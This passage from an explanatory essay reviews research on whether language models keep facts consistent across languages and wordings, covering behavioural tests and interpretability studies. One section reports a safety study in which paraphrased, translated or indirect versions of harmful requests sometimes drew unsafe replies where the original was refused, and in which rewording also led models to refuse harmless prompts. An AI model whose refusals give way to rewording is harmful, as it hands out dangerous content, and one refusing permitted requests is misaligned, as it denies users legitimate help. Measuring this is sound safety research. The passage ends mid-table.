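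For the English downhill questions this limit is 94 per cent, and the actual consistency, 61.5 per cent, is far below it. Ohmer and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 sums written out in words, such as "three hundred seventy-five plus twenty-three", and it got 99.4 per cent right in English but 45.2 per cent in German, which puts the limit at 45.8 per cent. Its consistency was 45.0 per cent, lower than for the downhill questions, but the difference in accuracy accounts for nearly all of the inconsistency. Ohmer and colleagues therefore leave sums out of their main comparison.

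Counts across many languages need a different correction. Researchers often report the share of questions with mixed results, meaning that the model was right in at least one language and wrong in at least one other. Suppose that a model answers in *n* languages, that its chance of being right is *p* each time, and that its answers are independent. The chance that it is right every time is *p* to the power *n*, and the chance that it is wrong every time is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. The chance of a mixed result is what remains:

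1 − *p*ⁿ − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With two languages and *p* = 0.5, the chance of mixed results is 1 − 0.25 − 0.25, or 50 per cent. With ten languages and *p* = 0.9, the chance of ten right answers is about 0.35 and the chance of ten wrong ones is negligible, so about 65 per cent of questions would have mixed results. The same model tested in two languages would have mixed results on only 18 per cent. A model that "contradicts itself on two-thirds of questions" could therefore be right nine times out of ten, and testing it in more languages would raise that share even if its accuracy stayed the same.

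A real model's answers are not independent, so the formula serves as a baseline for what would happen if nothing carried over from one language to another. A share of mixed results well below this baseline doesn't prove that knowledge is shared. A model that had learned each language separately could still find half the questions so easy that it always got them right and half so hard that it always got them wrong. Its accuracy would then be 50 per cent, with no mixed results.

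### Everyday trivia in six languages

In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, Mosolova and Seddah (2026) gave 30 models 3,300 multiple-choice questions from a quiz website, in English, French, Italian, Spanish, German and Dutch. On average, 52 per cent of the questions had mixed results. The models had between 7 and 70 billion weights, and all were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so the results don't cover closed commercial models such as those behind ChatGPT.

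The models' average accuracy was about 48 per cent. At that accuracy, if answers in the six languages were independent, the formula would give mixed results on about 97 per cent of questions. The models were far more consistent than that, but the figure of 52 per cent is poor evidence that they knew facts in some languages but not in others. A model that knew 31 per cent of the answers in every language, and guessed blindly among the four options on the other questions, would be right about 48 per cent of the time. It would have mixed results on about 57 per cent of the questions, even though none of its knowledge depended on language.

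Differences in accuracy between languages are better evidence, since blind guessing would affect every language equally. LLaMmlein, a model trained only on German, scored 46 per cent in German and 36 per cent in Italian and Spanish. Minerva, trained on Italian and English, scored about ten points higher in those languages than in German. These gaps are much larger than the margin of error of about two points. They are unsurprising, because both models had little training in their weaker languages and may have misunderstood the questions. But accuracy also varied in Aya Expanse 32B, a multilingual model and one of the strongest in the study, which scored 69 per cent in French and 61 per cent in Spanish and Dutch. Larger models were generally more accurate, but several still varied noticeably between languages.

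### Recognising false statements

Multiple-choice tests can hide a difference between languages, because a model only has to pick the most likely option. In *SWORD*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge single statements as true or false. They took 500 facts from Wikidata, a public database, and made four false versions of each by swapping one of the things the fact was about. Some swaps were random and others were more plausible. In "The capital of Morocco is Rabat", for example, a plausible swap might replace Rabat with another capital, and a random one might replace it with a violin. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then wrote each statement as a sentence in English, French, German, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Korean and Japanese.

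Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, had the clearest gap. It rejected 56 to 58 per cent of the plausible falsehoods in German but only 29 to 30 per cent in Korean. An ordinary multiple-choice test of general knowledge had shown a gap of only about five points between the two languages. Mistral Nemo, another small model, also did much worse in Korean and Japanese than in the European languages.

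A model can miss falsehoods simply because it tends to say "true". Llama accepted 88 per cent of the true statements in Korean, slightly more than in German, so it was readier to say "true" in Korean. But it was also worse at telling true statements from plausible false ones. It accepted the true ones only about 18 points more often in Korean, compared with about 42 points in German.

Alibaba's Qwen3-14B tended instead to reject Korean statements. It accepted only 21.6 per cent of the true ones, so its good record of rejecting Korean falsehoods is little evidence that it could tell true from false. Park and colleagues found no such gap in Gemini 2.5 Flash, but they warn that the model had written the test sentences and may have found its own phrasing easier to judge. Llama 3.1 doesn't officially support Korean or Japanese, so its poor results show what can happen when developers make little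 provision for a language, not that language models in general accept more falsehoods in Korean.

Park and colleagues also found that the models were no better at spotting absurd falsehoods than plausible ones. In 59 of 80 comparisons, they did at least as well on the plausible ones. Park and colleagues conclude that models rely on how familiar a combination of names is, without checking the fact. But absurd combinations should be less familiar, so relying on familiarity alone would make them easier to reject. Park and colleagues suggest that the models respond erratically to absurd sentences because they are so unlike the training text, which may be right but is a separate explanation.

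### Changing only a name

Translating a whole question changes almost every token. A more limited test keeps the sentence in English and translates only the name of its subject, so that "Paris is the capital of" begins with the Arabic or Tamil name for Paris. *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?* (Ai, Ihsani and Kan, 2025) compared the most likely continuations of these mixed sentences with those of the all-English originals, pairing English with 52 other languages. The models were small or old by current standards and included XLM-R, mT5, mT0, and versions of Llama 3 with 1 and 8 billion weights.

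The models tended to be less consistent when the name came from a language unlike English, and a different script was the biggest obstacle for two of the three types of model in the study. Larger models were only slightly more consistent. A poor translation of the question can't explain these results, since the rest of the sentence stayed in English. But a model that fails to recognise the Arabic name for Paris is like a person who has never learned that the morning star is the evening star. It may still answer correctly when the question uses the English name, so it would be a mistake to count its failure to recognise a name as contradictory beliefs about France.

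An earlier paper, *Cross-lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Fernández and Bisazza, 2023), measured consistency by comparing how a model ranked the possible answers in each language. Ohmer and colleagues report that it found a strong correlation between consistency and the number of word pieces two languages shared. Dutch and German share many, for instance, while English and Tamil use different letters. This suggested that transfer between languages was rather superficial, with a model carrying a fact across mainly because the important words look alike.

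Ai and colleagues tested whether a model needs word pieces shared between languages to be consistent across them. They compared XLM-R with XLM-V, a similar model with a vocabulary of about 900,000 tokens instead of 250,000. A larger vocabulary splits fewer words into pieces, so languages have fewer pieces in common. XLM-V was slightly more consistent, though it should have been less consistent if shared pieces were essential. This was only one pair of models and the difference was small, but the result suggests that a common script helps without being necessary. Training that explicitly matched words across languages helped more.

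### When the sources disagree

Many chatbots now search for documents before they answer, so the language of a question can also affect which source they follow. *Where's Waldo?* (Ki, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with facts that appeared in the French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali edition of Wikipedia but not in the English one. The researchers gave a model the articles from both editions, in random order, and asked about the fact in either English or the other language. To make it unlikely that the model was answering from memory, they used only facts more recent than its training data and only questions it had got wrong in both languages without the articles.

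Some of the models in this study were newer and more capable than any in the studies above. Ki and colleagues tested three small models with 8 billion weights each (Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Aya Expanse), along with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.5, Grok-4.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When only one article contained the fact, the small models scored 12 to 18 points higher if the question was in that article's language. The other five showed little or no difference. They could use a fact from, say, a Korean article to answer a question in English about as well as a question in Korean.

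This is evidence that a capable model can still use what a text says when the language changes. The evidence is limited, because reading a fact in an article is easier than recalling it from training.

Ki and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 insert a conflicting version of the fact into the English article, for example by changing a date or a name. The answers then strongly favoured the article in the language of the question. A Korean speaker and an English speaker could therefore ask the same question and get different answers from the same two articles.

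The model could read both articles but had no indication of which was right, so this problem is different from a failure to understand. If it had to choose one, the language of the question was one way to decide. Reporting that the sources disagreed would have been better, as Ki and colleagues recommend. Further training reduced the preference considerably, which suggests that it is at least partly a tendency developers can change.

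### Why an answer changes

A model's answer can change between languages because the model never had the fact, it chose its tokens at random, the translation was poor, or it had the fact but failed to retrieve it. We can't tell which from the answer alone, and only the last would show that the model's knowledge depends on the form of the question.

Random choice is the easiest explanation to check, because researchers can ask the same question again in the same words. Park and colleagues ran their small models five times each and found almost no variation, so chance can't explain the gap between German and Korean. Mosolova and Seddah avoided random choice by using software to compare the probabilities the model gave the four options. This doesn't prevent guessing, because a model with no relevant information still gives one option the highest probability, and a translation can change which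 one.

Poor translation was probably not the main cause of the inconsistency in Ohmer and colleagues' tests, because better translations did little to reduce it. When they discarded the weaker translations in the language-understanding tests, consistency changed by less than three points in either direction. When they replaced the model's translations of the test material with existing reference translations, GPT-3.5 became slightly less consistent in six of seven comparisons, by up to 5.2 points.

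Park and colleagues couldn't check the sentences in every language, but between them they read Korean well and Japanese at a conversational level. Llama and Mistral Nemo did worst in those two languages, so the team would probably have noticed serious mistakes in the sentences there.

It is harder to show that a fact is missing. GPT-3.5 was more consistent on questions it had answered correctly in English than on those it had got wrong. Ohmer and colleagues take this as a sign that it had learned some correct answers separately in each language. They reason that a single store of facts should produce the same mistakes in every language, and that a shared mistake is therefore better evidence of a single store than a shared correct answer. But missing facts could produce the same pattern, because a model that hasn't stored a fact has to guess, and its guess can change with the wording. The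 instruction to reply with only a name or a number also encouraged guessing, although even without it GPT-3.5 seldom replied that it didn't know on most of the topics.

Letting a model search the web is one way to test whether it lacks the facts it needs. In a small experiment on the French trivia questions, Mosolova and Seddah found that a search tool raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B from 47 to 79 per cent and that of Llama 3.1 8B from 51 to 63 per cent. This suggests that many of the wrong answers came from facts the models hadn't stored. But looking something up also helps a person who knows it but can't recall it, so the experiment doesn't distinguish missing facts from failed recall.

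To show that a model has a fact but fails to reach it, researchers need to find a question that it answers reliably in one language and fails to answer in another that it understands. Ohmer and colleagues looked for signs of this by testing whether a model answered questions about a country more accurately in that country's language. GPT-3.5's accuracy on Dutch writers was almost four points higher in Dutch than its average across all five languages tested. The same pattern appeared for the other languages and for companies, except in the case of Italian writers. This fits the idea that the model had learned some facts in a form tied to one language, but the differences were small, so the language made little difference to most facts. Because these results are averages, they also don't identify any particular fact that the model had but couldn't reach.

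The sums in words are a clearer case, although they test a skill rather than a fact. GPT-3.5 could add almost perfectly when the numbers were in English words, and it translated 99.6 per cent of the pairs of numbers correctly into German. Yet it got fewer than half the German sums right. Ohmer and colleagues suggest that numbers written out in words may be rare in the training text, especially outside English. The model had to reply with the number alone, so it had no room to translate the sum into English before adding. GPT-3.5 could add, but its ability to do so depended heavily on the language of the numbers. Researchers have to look inside the model to find where the process broke down, because the answers alone can't show it.

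## What the inside of the models shows about shared concepts

A model that names Canada's capital correctly in English but wrongly in Chinese could have at least two designs. It might keep a separate store of facts for each language, with a gap or a mistake in the Chinese one. Or it might keep a single store, and fail either to connect the Chinese question to it or to put what it retrieves into Chinese. The answers alone can't show which design a model has, but its internal activity should differ between the two, and researchers can record that activity if they have the model's weights.

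### How researchers look inside

A model passes text through a stack of layers. Between layers, it holds a list of numbers for each token, which researchers call the hidden state. The list is often a few thousand numbers long. Each layer updates the hidden state by adding to its numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

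Researchers can look inside a model by taking the hidden state from, say, layer 20 and converting it into scores for each token as if layer 20 were the last. This technique, called the logit lens, might show that "Ottawa" already ranks first at that layer. The technique is biased because it can produce only tokens from the vocabulary, so a hidden state that represented an idea in no particular language would still come out as the nearest word in some language.

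Researchers also break hidden states down into features, which are patterns of numbers that tend to appear when the text involves a particular thing, such as smallness or the end of a sentence. They often find features by training a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that approximates each hidden state *x* as a weighted sum,

*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ,

where each *d* is a fixed pattern and nearly all of the weights *f* are zero. A feature is active when its weight is above zero. If a French question and its Chinese translation activate the same features, the model may be representing them in the same way.

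Neither method shows that the model uses what researchers find. To test that, researchers change the hidden state partway through and let the remaining layers run. They can add a pattern, copy in part of the hidden state from another question, or switch off a component. For example, a model asked for the opposite of "small" answers "large". If replacing the "small" feature with a "hot" one changes the answer to "cold", the feature helped produce the answer.

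### One question, layer by layer

The question about Canada comes from Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Multilinguality*. They tested two open models, Meta's LLaMA2 7B and the much smaller BLOOM 560M. English made up about 90 per cent of LLaMA2's training text and 31 per cent of BLOOM's. Their 2,619 facts cover 20 relations, such as a country's capital or a person's field of work. Every question ended with the equivalent of "The answer is:", and they recorded the hidden state at the last token.

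To find out what the hidden state contained at each layer, they compared questions in different languages. In some pairs, both questions were about the same fact, such as the capital of Canada in English and in Chinese. In others, one question was about the capital of Canada and the other was about the capital of Spain or the official language of Spain. They measured the similarity of two hidden states *a* and *b* by the cosine of the angle between them, *a*·*b* / (|*a*||*b*|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

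In LLaMA2, which has 32 layers, the hidden states for questions about different relations began to diverge at around layer 9, by which point they reflected the kind of fact the question asked for. From layer 12, the hidden states for questions about the capitals of Canada and Spain diverged too, as the model began to retrieve a particular answer. The hidden states for questions about the same fact in different languages remained similar until layer 28, with an average cosine similarity that peaked at around 0.8, and then diverged.

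Results from the logit lens were consistent with this. Through the middle layers, the correct answer rose in the ranking both in English and in the language of the question. After layer 28, the English word fell while the word in the question's language kept rising. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model first works out the relation, then retrieves the answer in a largely shared concept space, and only near the end converts it into the output language.

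When LLaMA2 was asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, "Ottawa" appeared in its middle layers, but it answered "Toronto". Asked in Spanish for the capital of the Netherlands, it answered "The Hague", although "Amsterdam" had ranked first in English a few layers earlier. Wang and colleagues chose questions that the models could answer in English, so the models already had the relevant knowledge, but these examples show that the correct answer also appeared while the model was processing a question in Chinese or Spanish. On average, the wrong answer overtook the right one only in the final layers.

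If those layers cause the error, skipping them should help. For each language, Wang and colleagues estimated a simple formula that goes straight from a late hidden state to the final one:

*h*(final) ≈ *W* *h*(*n*) + *b*

They derived *W* and *b* from questions the model already answered correctly, and set *n* to layer 30 in LLaMA2 and layer 21 of 24 in BLOOM. Average accuracy rose from 71.5 to 76.1 per cent in LLaMA2 and from 43.2 to 51.7 per cent in BLOOM. They derived the formula without using the answers to the questions the model got wrong, so for at least some of those questions the right answer was still recoverable shortly before the model gave the wrong one.

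The gain is about one error in six. Some of the remaining errors must concern facts that the models lacked in every language. The shortcut also begins after the models have started converting into the output language, so it can't repair anything that goes wrong earlier.

### When the name is the problem

Before a model can retrieve anything about France from a Japanese question, it has to connect the Japanese name with the country. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, looked for failures at this step. They tested 12 open models on the same 2,619 facts in 17 languages, and separately asked the models to translate the names in each fact. They measured consistency between two languages as the number of facts a model gets right in both, divided by the number it gets right in at least one.

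Models were more consistent between languages when they could translate names between them, with a correlation above 0.7 for the name of the question's subject. This is weak evidence by itself, because a model that has learned little Korean will be bad at both translating Korean names and answering Korean questions, whether or not one causes the other. The results for individual facts are stronger evidence that being able to translate the subject or the answer is close to necessary for being right in both languages, but not enough. When a model could translate neither in either direction, it was right in both languages less than 10 per cent of the time. Llama 3.1 8B could translate at least one of the names for 99 per cent of the facts, but got only 60 per cent right in both languages.

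Liu and colleagues then added the English name in brackets after the original one, so a Japanese question about France contained both names but was otherwise still in Japanese. The accuracy of OLMo 2 13B, a model trained mainly on English, rose from 43 to 56 per cent. Gemma 3 12B, a multilingual model from Google, improved only from 73 to 76 per cent. Since the answer can't be worked out from the word "France" alone, OLMo must have had many facts that it could retrieve from an English name but not from a Japanese one.

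### Whether models "think in English"

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler et al., 2024) used the logit lens on LLaMA2 and found English words in the middle layers even when neither the input nor the output was in English. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that LLaMA2 uses English as a pivot between other languages, while *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) cites it as evidence for a concept space that belongs to no language. Both descriptions make sense if the space is abstract but closer to English than to other languages.

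Schut and colleagues argue that models choose important words in an English-centred space. They had four open models write 720 sentences each and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the model's layers before the model produced the word. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote a French sentence about a boat on a lake, the English words "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared first. The English equivalents of small grammatical words such as "du" and "le" usually didn't appear first.

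The proportion of words that passed through English varied by model. In Mandarin, where no word can count as English just because it is spelled the same, it was 71 per cent in Gemma 2 27B, which had the least multilingual training of the four models, and 41 per cent in Aya 23 35B, which had the most.

The researchers also tried to push the models towards a topic, such as animals, by adding a pattern to the hidden state. Patterns computed from English sentences worked better than patterns computed from sentences in the language the model was writing in. If the concept space were neutral between languages, the source of the pattern should make little difference, so this result could mean that the space favours English. A more modest explanation is that the models handle English best, so English sentences give a cleaner estimate of the same underlying pattern.

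Another of their experiments supports a shared store. They averaged the hidden states for "the capital of Canada" in English and in Dutch, in varying proportions. If each state were the sum of a part for Ottawa and a part for the language,

*h*(English) = *h*(Ottawa) + *h*(in English),
*h*(Dutch) = *h*(Ottawa) + *h*(in Dutch),

then any mixture of the two would contain the whole of *h*(Ottawa) and vary only in language. The models mostly behaved this way. Accuracy on the mixtures generally lay between the accuracies in the two languages, and what changed was the language of the answer, with some preference for English.

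Evidence from models trained on less English suggests that "thinking in English" comes from the training data. When BLOOM was given a question in Chinese, its middle layers produced a mixture of English, French, Spanish and other European words. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs* (2025) examined this more directly by training models on different mixtures of languages. These models used nearly identical representations across languages, and features specific to the output language appeared in the later layers.

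Most of this work concerns open-weight models, but *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. Anthropic reports that when researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the same core features for smallness and oppositeness became active. According to a blog review of the paper, the researchers could also separately change the word, the operation (from opposite to synonym) or the output language, and the model's answer changed accordingly. The review adds that Haiku had more features in common between languages than smaller models did.

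Separate French and Chinese systems seem unlikely to produce these results. Saying that models "think in English" is also too strong, because an English word in the logit lens may only be the nearest label for a state the model uses for several languages. The evidence better supports a partly shared space whose layout reflects the languages the model saw most. English speakers benefit from that layout because their questions and answers need less conversion.

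### Similar features that can't replace each other

Two hidden states can look alike and still affect the model's output differently. Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on five open models with 1.7 to 4 billion weights. The models solved school mathematics problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to represent each hidden state with at most 128 active features, then counted how many of these features were the same in two languages.

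In Gemma 3 4B, 87 to 96 per cent of active features were shared across languages, compared with only 4 to 6 per cent in Llama 3.2 3B. In the smaller of two Qwen models, the proportion rose from 11 per cent in the earliest layer tested to 62 per cent in the last. Models of roughly the same size therefore appear, at least with this method, to organise their languages very differently.

Many of Gemma's shared features had little to do with the problem at hand, which weakens the evidence its figure gives for a single store. About 90 per cent were the same even for unrelated problems. Among the features shared most consistently across the models, Bogdanov and Huang found some that mark the end of a sentence or the verb that introduces an answer. Such features show that a model treats the structure of a solution similarly in several languages, but they provide little evidence of whether it does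 the arithmetic in the same way.

The researchers then took the features that were active in both languages and replaced their values in one language with the values from the other. If the features do the same job, the model's next-token probabilities should hardly change. They measured the change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL = Σ *p*(*t*) log [*p*(*t*) / *q*(*t*)],

where *p*(*t*) is the probability of token *t* before the swap, *q*(*t*) is its probability afterwards, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. From the average for swaps between languages they subtracted the average for swaps within one language, and divided by the number of features swapped.

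They also trained a second autoencoder to describe the same problem with similar features in every language. This changed only the description of the hidden states, not the models. Similarity between languages rose in nearly every layer. Swaps became less disruptive per feature in all 25 Qwen layers they tested, but in only 7 of 17 Llama layers, 7 of 20 layers in Microsoft's Phi-3 and none of the 16 Gemma layers.

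A similarity score therefore depends partly on how researchers describe the hidden states, and a high score doesn't show that one language's representation can replace another's. The same caution applies to the cosine of 0.8 that Wang and colleagues reported for LLaMA2, although they compared questions about different facts and also repaired some of the answers. Bogdanov and Huang kept only problems that a model had solved in all six languages, so their results can't explain why a model fails in one of them.

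### Locating a fact through its failures

When a model answers a question correctly in some languages but not others, the difference can help researchers find the parts of the model that the fact depends on. In *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) studied GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion weights, and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Nearly every layer of these models has 128 small blocks called experts, and a router sends each token to eight of them. The researchers asked obscure factual questions in 12 to 42 languages. For each question, they looked for experts that the router used more in the languages where the model answered correctly than in the others.

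They then switched off the experts they had found, about 20 out of roughly 6,000, and asked again. GLM now got 48.0 per cent of its previously correct answers wrong, and Qwen 35.5 per cent. Switching off the same number of random experts caused errors in only 5.0 and 4.4 per cent, respectively. Switching off experts identified for a different question caused errors in about 7 per cent in both models, so most of the damage was specific to the fact.

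This result is hard to reconcile with completely separate stores for each language, since one small set of experts affected the same answer in many languages. GLM could no longer answer 69 of 381 questions correctly in any language. But the method looked for experts shared by the languages in which the model had succeeded, so it would tend to miss one that mattered only in Korean. Bandarkar and colleagues also caution that these experts may help retrieve the fact without storing it. More than half of the answers remained correct, which they attribute partly to alternative routes through the network.

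When the researchers did the opposite and made the router favour the relevant experts in every language, performance did not improve. They attribute this to the experts needing the right input from earlier layers, which a badly processed question doesn't provide. Disabling an answer can show that a component was necessary, but an intervention would have to restore an answer to show that the model had the fact all along.

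### From repair to hidden knowledge

If a small change to the model or the question brings back a correct answer, and the change contains no information about that answer, the fact must already have been in the model but not accessed. Such a repair suggests a failure of performance and helps to locate what interfered.

Training can also serve as a repair, provided it doesn't teach the facts in the test. In *PolyFact*, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo 2 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B on multiple-choice questions in 12 languages. The model made eight attempts at each fact, answering once in every language per attempt. An attempt earned 1 point for each correct answer, lost half a point for each answer that wasn't among the options, and earned a bonus point if all 12 answers were correct. The training compared scores across languages, so it concentrated on facts that the model got right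 in some languages and wrong in others.

The researchers then tested open-ended recall with the questions that Wang and colleagues had compiled, leaving out facts that overlapped with the training. In ten languages that the training had not used, accuracy rose by 5.9 points in OLMo and 8.2 points in Qwen. Ordinary training on the correct answers, one language at a time, changed these figures by −0.3 and +4.1 points. Three kinds of repair thus used versions of the same set of questions:

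| Change | Model | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping the last layers | LLaMA2 7B | 71.5 | 76.1 |
| Skipping the last layers | BLOOM 560M | 43.2 | 51.7 |
| Adding the English name to the question | Gemma 3 12B | 73 | 76 |
| Adding the English name to the question | OLMo 2 13B | 43 | 56 |
| Consistency training, tested in ten other languages | OLMo 2 7B | 13.3 | 19.2 |
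| Consistency training, tested in ten other languages | Qwen 2.5 7B | 35.8 | 44.0 |

The languages differ from test to test, so only the change within each row is meaningful. In every row, a model gave correct answers that it had previously failed to give, without having been told them. The gains are modest. Qwen went from getting 5.3 per cent of facts right in all 12 training languages to 7.7 per cent, and OLMo's share barely changed from 1.7 per cent. The repairs do not show how many of the remaining errors are due to missing facts.

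Some of the recovered answers may never have been factual errors. The tests accept only the expected name in the expected language, so "London" counts as wrong when the answer to a Spanish question should be "Londres". Von Rad and colleagues describe this case in OLMo, whose layers ranked "London" highly and "Londres" poorly until the training reversed the order. A Spanish speaker who received "London" would have no reason to think that the model didn't know the city. These scores therefore don't distinguish between not knowing a fact and not finding the local word for it.

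It is less clear that the training made OLMo's representations more alike across languages. The researchers counted the neurons (individual units in a layer) that were active mainly for one language. After training, English had 38 per cent more of these neurons and Bengali 36 per cent fewer. They interpret the overall pattern as reduced specialisation. However, their method always selects the most specialised 1 per cent of neurons, so it can show how specialisation moves between languages and layers but not whether it fell overall. They also didn't switch any of these neurons off to see whether answers changed.

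When a question has several valid answers, a model may be more likely to give one in English and another in German. This can happen, for example, when it is asked the nationality of someone with two citizenships. In *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, Manev (2026) used such questions and tried to make Gemma 3 12B answer them in English as it would in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. He compared the distributions of answers using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common.

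Telling the model to answer from the perspective of a person from the relevant language group worked well. In one set of German comparisons, this instruction cut the distance from 0.524 to 0.396. Adding a pattern to the hidden state cut it to 0.436, but this method often made answers to ordinary factual questions worse. One Bulgarian pattern worsened answers on 182 subjects and improved them on 36. On a separate set of everyday choices, written in English, the instruction raised the share of answers typical of the target culture from 33 to 86 per cent, while the added pattern had almost no effect.

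The model therefore had access to the answers that German speakers get when it was reading English. Manev concludes that inconsistency comes at least partly from how the model selects among answers it already has. But his instruction also tells the model what sort of answer to give, which changes the meaning of the request, so the experiment doesn't test access alone. And where both nationalities are correct, shifting the model's preference from one to the other doesn't correct a mistake.

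### One belief in several languages

For many well-known facts, the experiments on LLaMA2 favour a single internal state, and so a single belief in Fodor's thin sense, with separate routes into and out of it for each language. When one route fails, the resulting error is poor evidence that the model has contradictory beliefs. The case for a single belief is much weaker for obscure facts, and for models like Llama 3.2 3B that share few features across languages. Most of this work also used models with fewer than 15 billion weights, and the newest commercial models may be organised differently.

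Bender and Koller could accept all of this and still regard the shared state as no more than a very compact dictionary. Interventions show that the state helps produce the answer, which rules out a separate list of memorised phrases for each language, but they don't establish whether using that state amounts to grasping a meaning. Sharing a state across languages also doesn't make the model inwardly like a bilingual person, since training could favour a shared state for its efficiency whether or not brains work the same way.

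## Tests that change style or grammar but keep the meaning

GPT-3.5 became less consistent when Ohmer and colleagues reworded English questions in English, even though the model didn't have to recognise a foreign name or find a local word. Researchers call this surface-form sensitivity, which means that a model's behaviour changes when the form of a request changes but its meaning doesn't.

### How often rewording changes a decision

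*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested how the form of a request affects safety, using 370 harmful requests from public safety tests that a model ought to refuse. Each request was also given in four other versions: a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 all received the same texts. Claude then judged whether each reply contained usable harmful content. A person who labelled 185 replies without seeing Claude's judgments mostly agreed with them.

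On average, rewording the requests had little effect on how often the models gave unsafe replies. Across the five models, 12.4 per cent of replies to the original requests were unsafe, compared with 7.9 to 12.5 per cent for the reworded versions. Zhou and colleagues made 20 comparisons, each between one model's replies to the originals and its replies to one kind of rewording. Six showed a difference too large to put down to chance, and in five of those the rewording made unsafe replies less common. The tests could detect only fairly large differences, so they may have missed smaller ones.

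Replies to many individual requests changed in ways that these averages don't show. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe replies to 14.9 per cent of the originals and to a smaller share of every other version. Yet 13 per cent of the requests got a safe reply in the original wording and an unsafe one in at least one other version. Rewording can therefore weaken a refusal, although no single kind of rewording did so across all the models.

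Rewording also made models refuse some harmless requests. Zhou and colleagues repeated the test with 250 prompts that a model should answer. Depending on the model, 6 to 18 per cent of them got an answer in the original wording but a refusal in another version. These new refusals suggest that rewording does not simply weaken a model's safety training.

As a baseline, the researchers sent each original request, unchanged, five times to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. They switched off the random choice of tokens, but small differences in computation can still change the output. The wording of DeepSeek's replies varied in 98 per cent of the repeats, but none of the 370 requests went from a safe reply to an unsafe one in either model. Rewording the requests caused that change for 9.2 per cent of them in GPT-4o-mini and 6.2 per cent in DeepSeek, so random variation does not explain the effect in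 these two models. Rewording had the largest effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the researchers did not measure a baseline for it.

Adding versions can raise the share of requests with at least one unsafe reply but cannot lower it, and the same is true of mixed results across languages. If the replies to the five versions had been independent, 26 to 58 per cent of requests would have had at least one unsafe reply. The actual figures were 12 to 28 per cent, so unsafe replies tended to cluster on the same requests. An English request and its Chinese translation share almost nothing except their content, so this clustering suggests that content still had a large influence on what the models did.

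Some of the rewordings also changed the content. Claude rated 92 to 94 per cent of the paraphrases, translations and mixed-language versions as keeping the intent of the original, but only 82 per cent of the indirect questions. An indirect question can turn a request for help into an abstract enquiry, so a model that treats the two differently may be interpreting both correctly. The indirect questions also produced the largest fall in unsafe replies, from 18.9 to 6.8 per cent in DeepSeek.

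Leaving out the versions that had lost the original intent made little difference to the total. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of requests with at least one unsafe reply fell from 27.8 to 25.9 per cent. But Claude judged both the intent and the safety of the replies, so this check wasn't fully independent. Two of the four kinds of rewording also used Chinese, so only the paraphrases and indirect questions test wording within English.

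### Ignoring meaning and weighing form too heavily

A model may respond mostly to a request's meaning and still change its answer when the wording changes. Suppose a model refuses any request that scores above zero for harmfulness, where the content adds between −10 and 10 to the score and the wording adds between −1 and 1. The wording would affect the decision only when the content scored between −1 and 1. Most requests would get the same decision in every version, a few would flip in either direction, and the overall refusal rate would barely change. Zhou and colleagues found roughly this pattern, though they didn't check whether the requests that flipped were borderline.

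Tests that change style or grammar but keep the meaning can show that form influences a model's answers too much, because the answers should stay the same. To show that a model ignores meaning, researchers have to keep the form fixed and change the meaning so that the answer should change. A model that still gave the same answer would be responding to something other than what the words say.

### When grammar becomes a cue to the subject

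*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) tests both kinds of change in one experiment. It studies syntactic templates, which are recurring sequences of parts of speech. For example, "Where is Paris located?" follows the template adverb, verb, name, verb. If geography questions in the training text usually follow this template, a model could learn to treat the template itself as a sign that the answer is a country.

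The researchers used five versions of each prompt:

| Version | Example | Same grammar | Same meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | Yes | Yes |
| Synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | Yes | Yes |
| Antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | Yes | No |
| Nonsense | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | Yes | No |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | No | Yes |

In their leading example, a model answers "France" even to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which doesn't ask anything.

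To study the effect under controlled conditions, Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) OLMo-2 models of three sizes on 21,606 synthetic examples built from facts in Wikipedia. Each kind of fact, such as a place's country or a book's author, had its own template, so the grammar always matched the subject area. They then tested the models on each fact, using its own template ("within the domain") and a template from a different subject area ("across domains"). The table gives the share of correct answers, first within the domain and then across domains, for the OLMo-2 versions trained to follow instructions.

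| Version | 1 billion weights | 7 billion weights | 13 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
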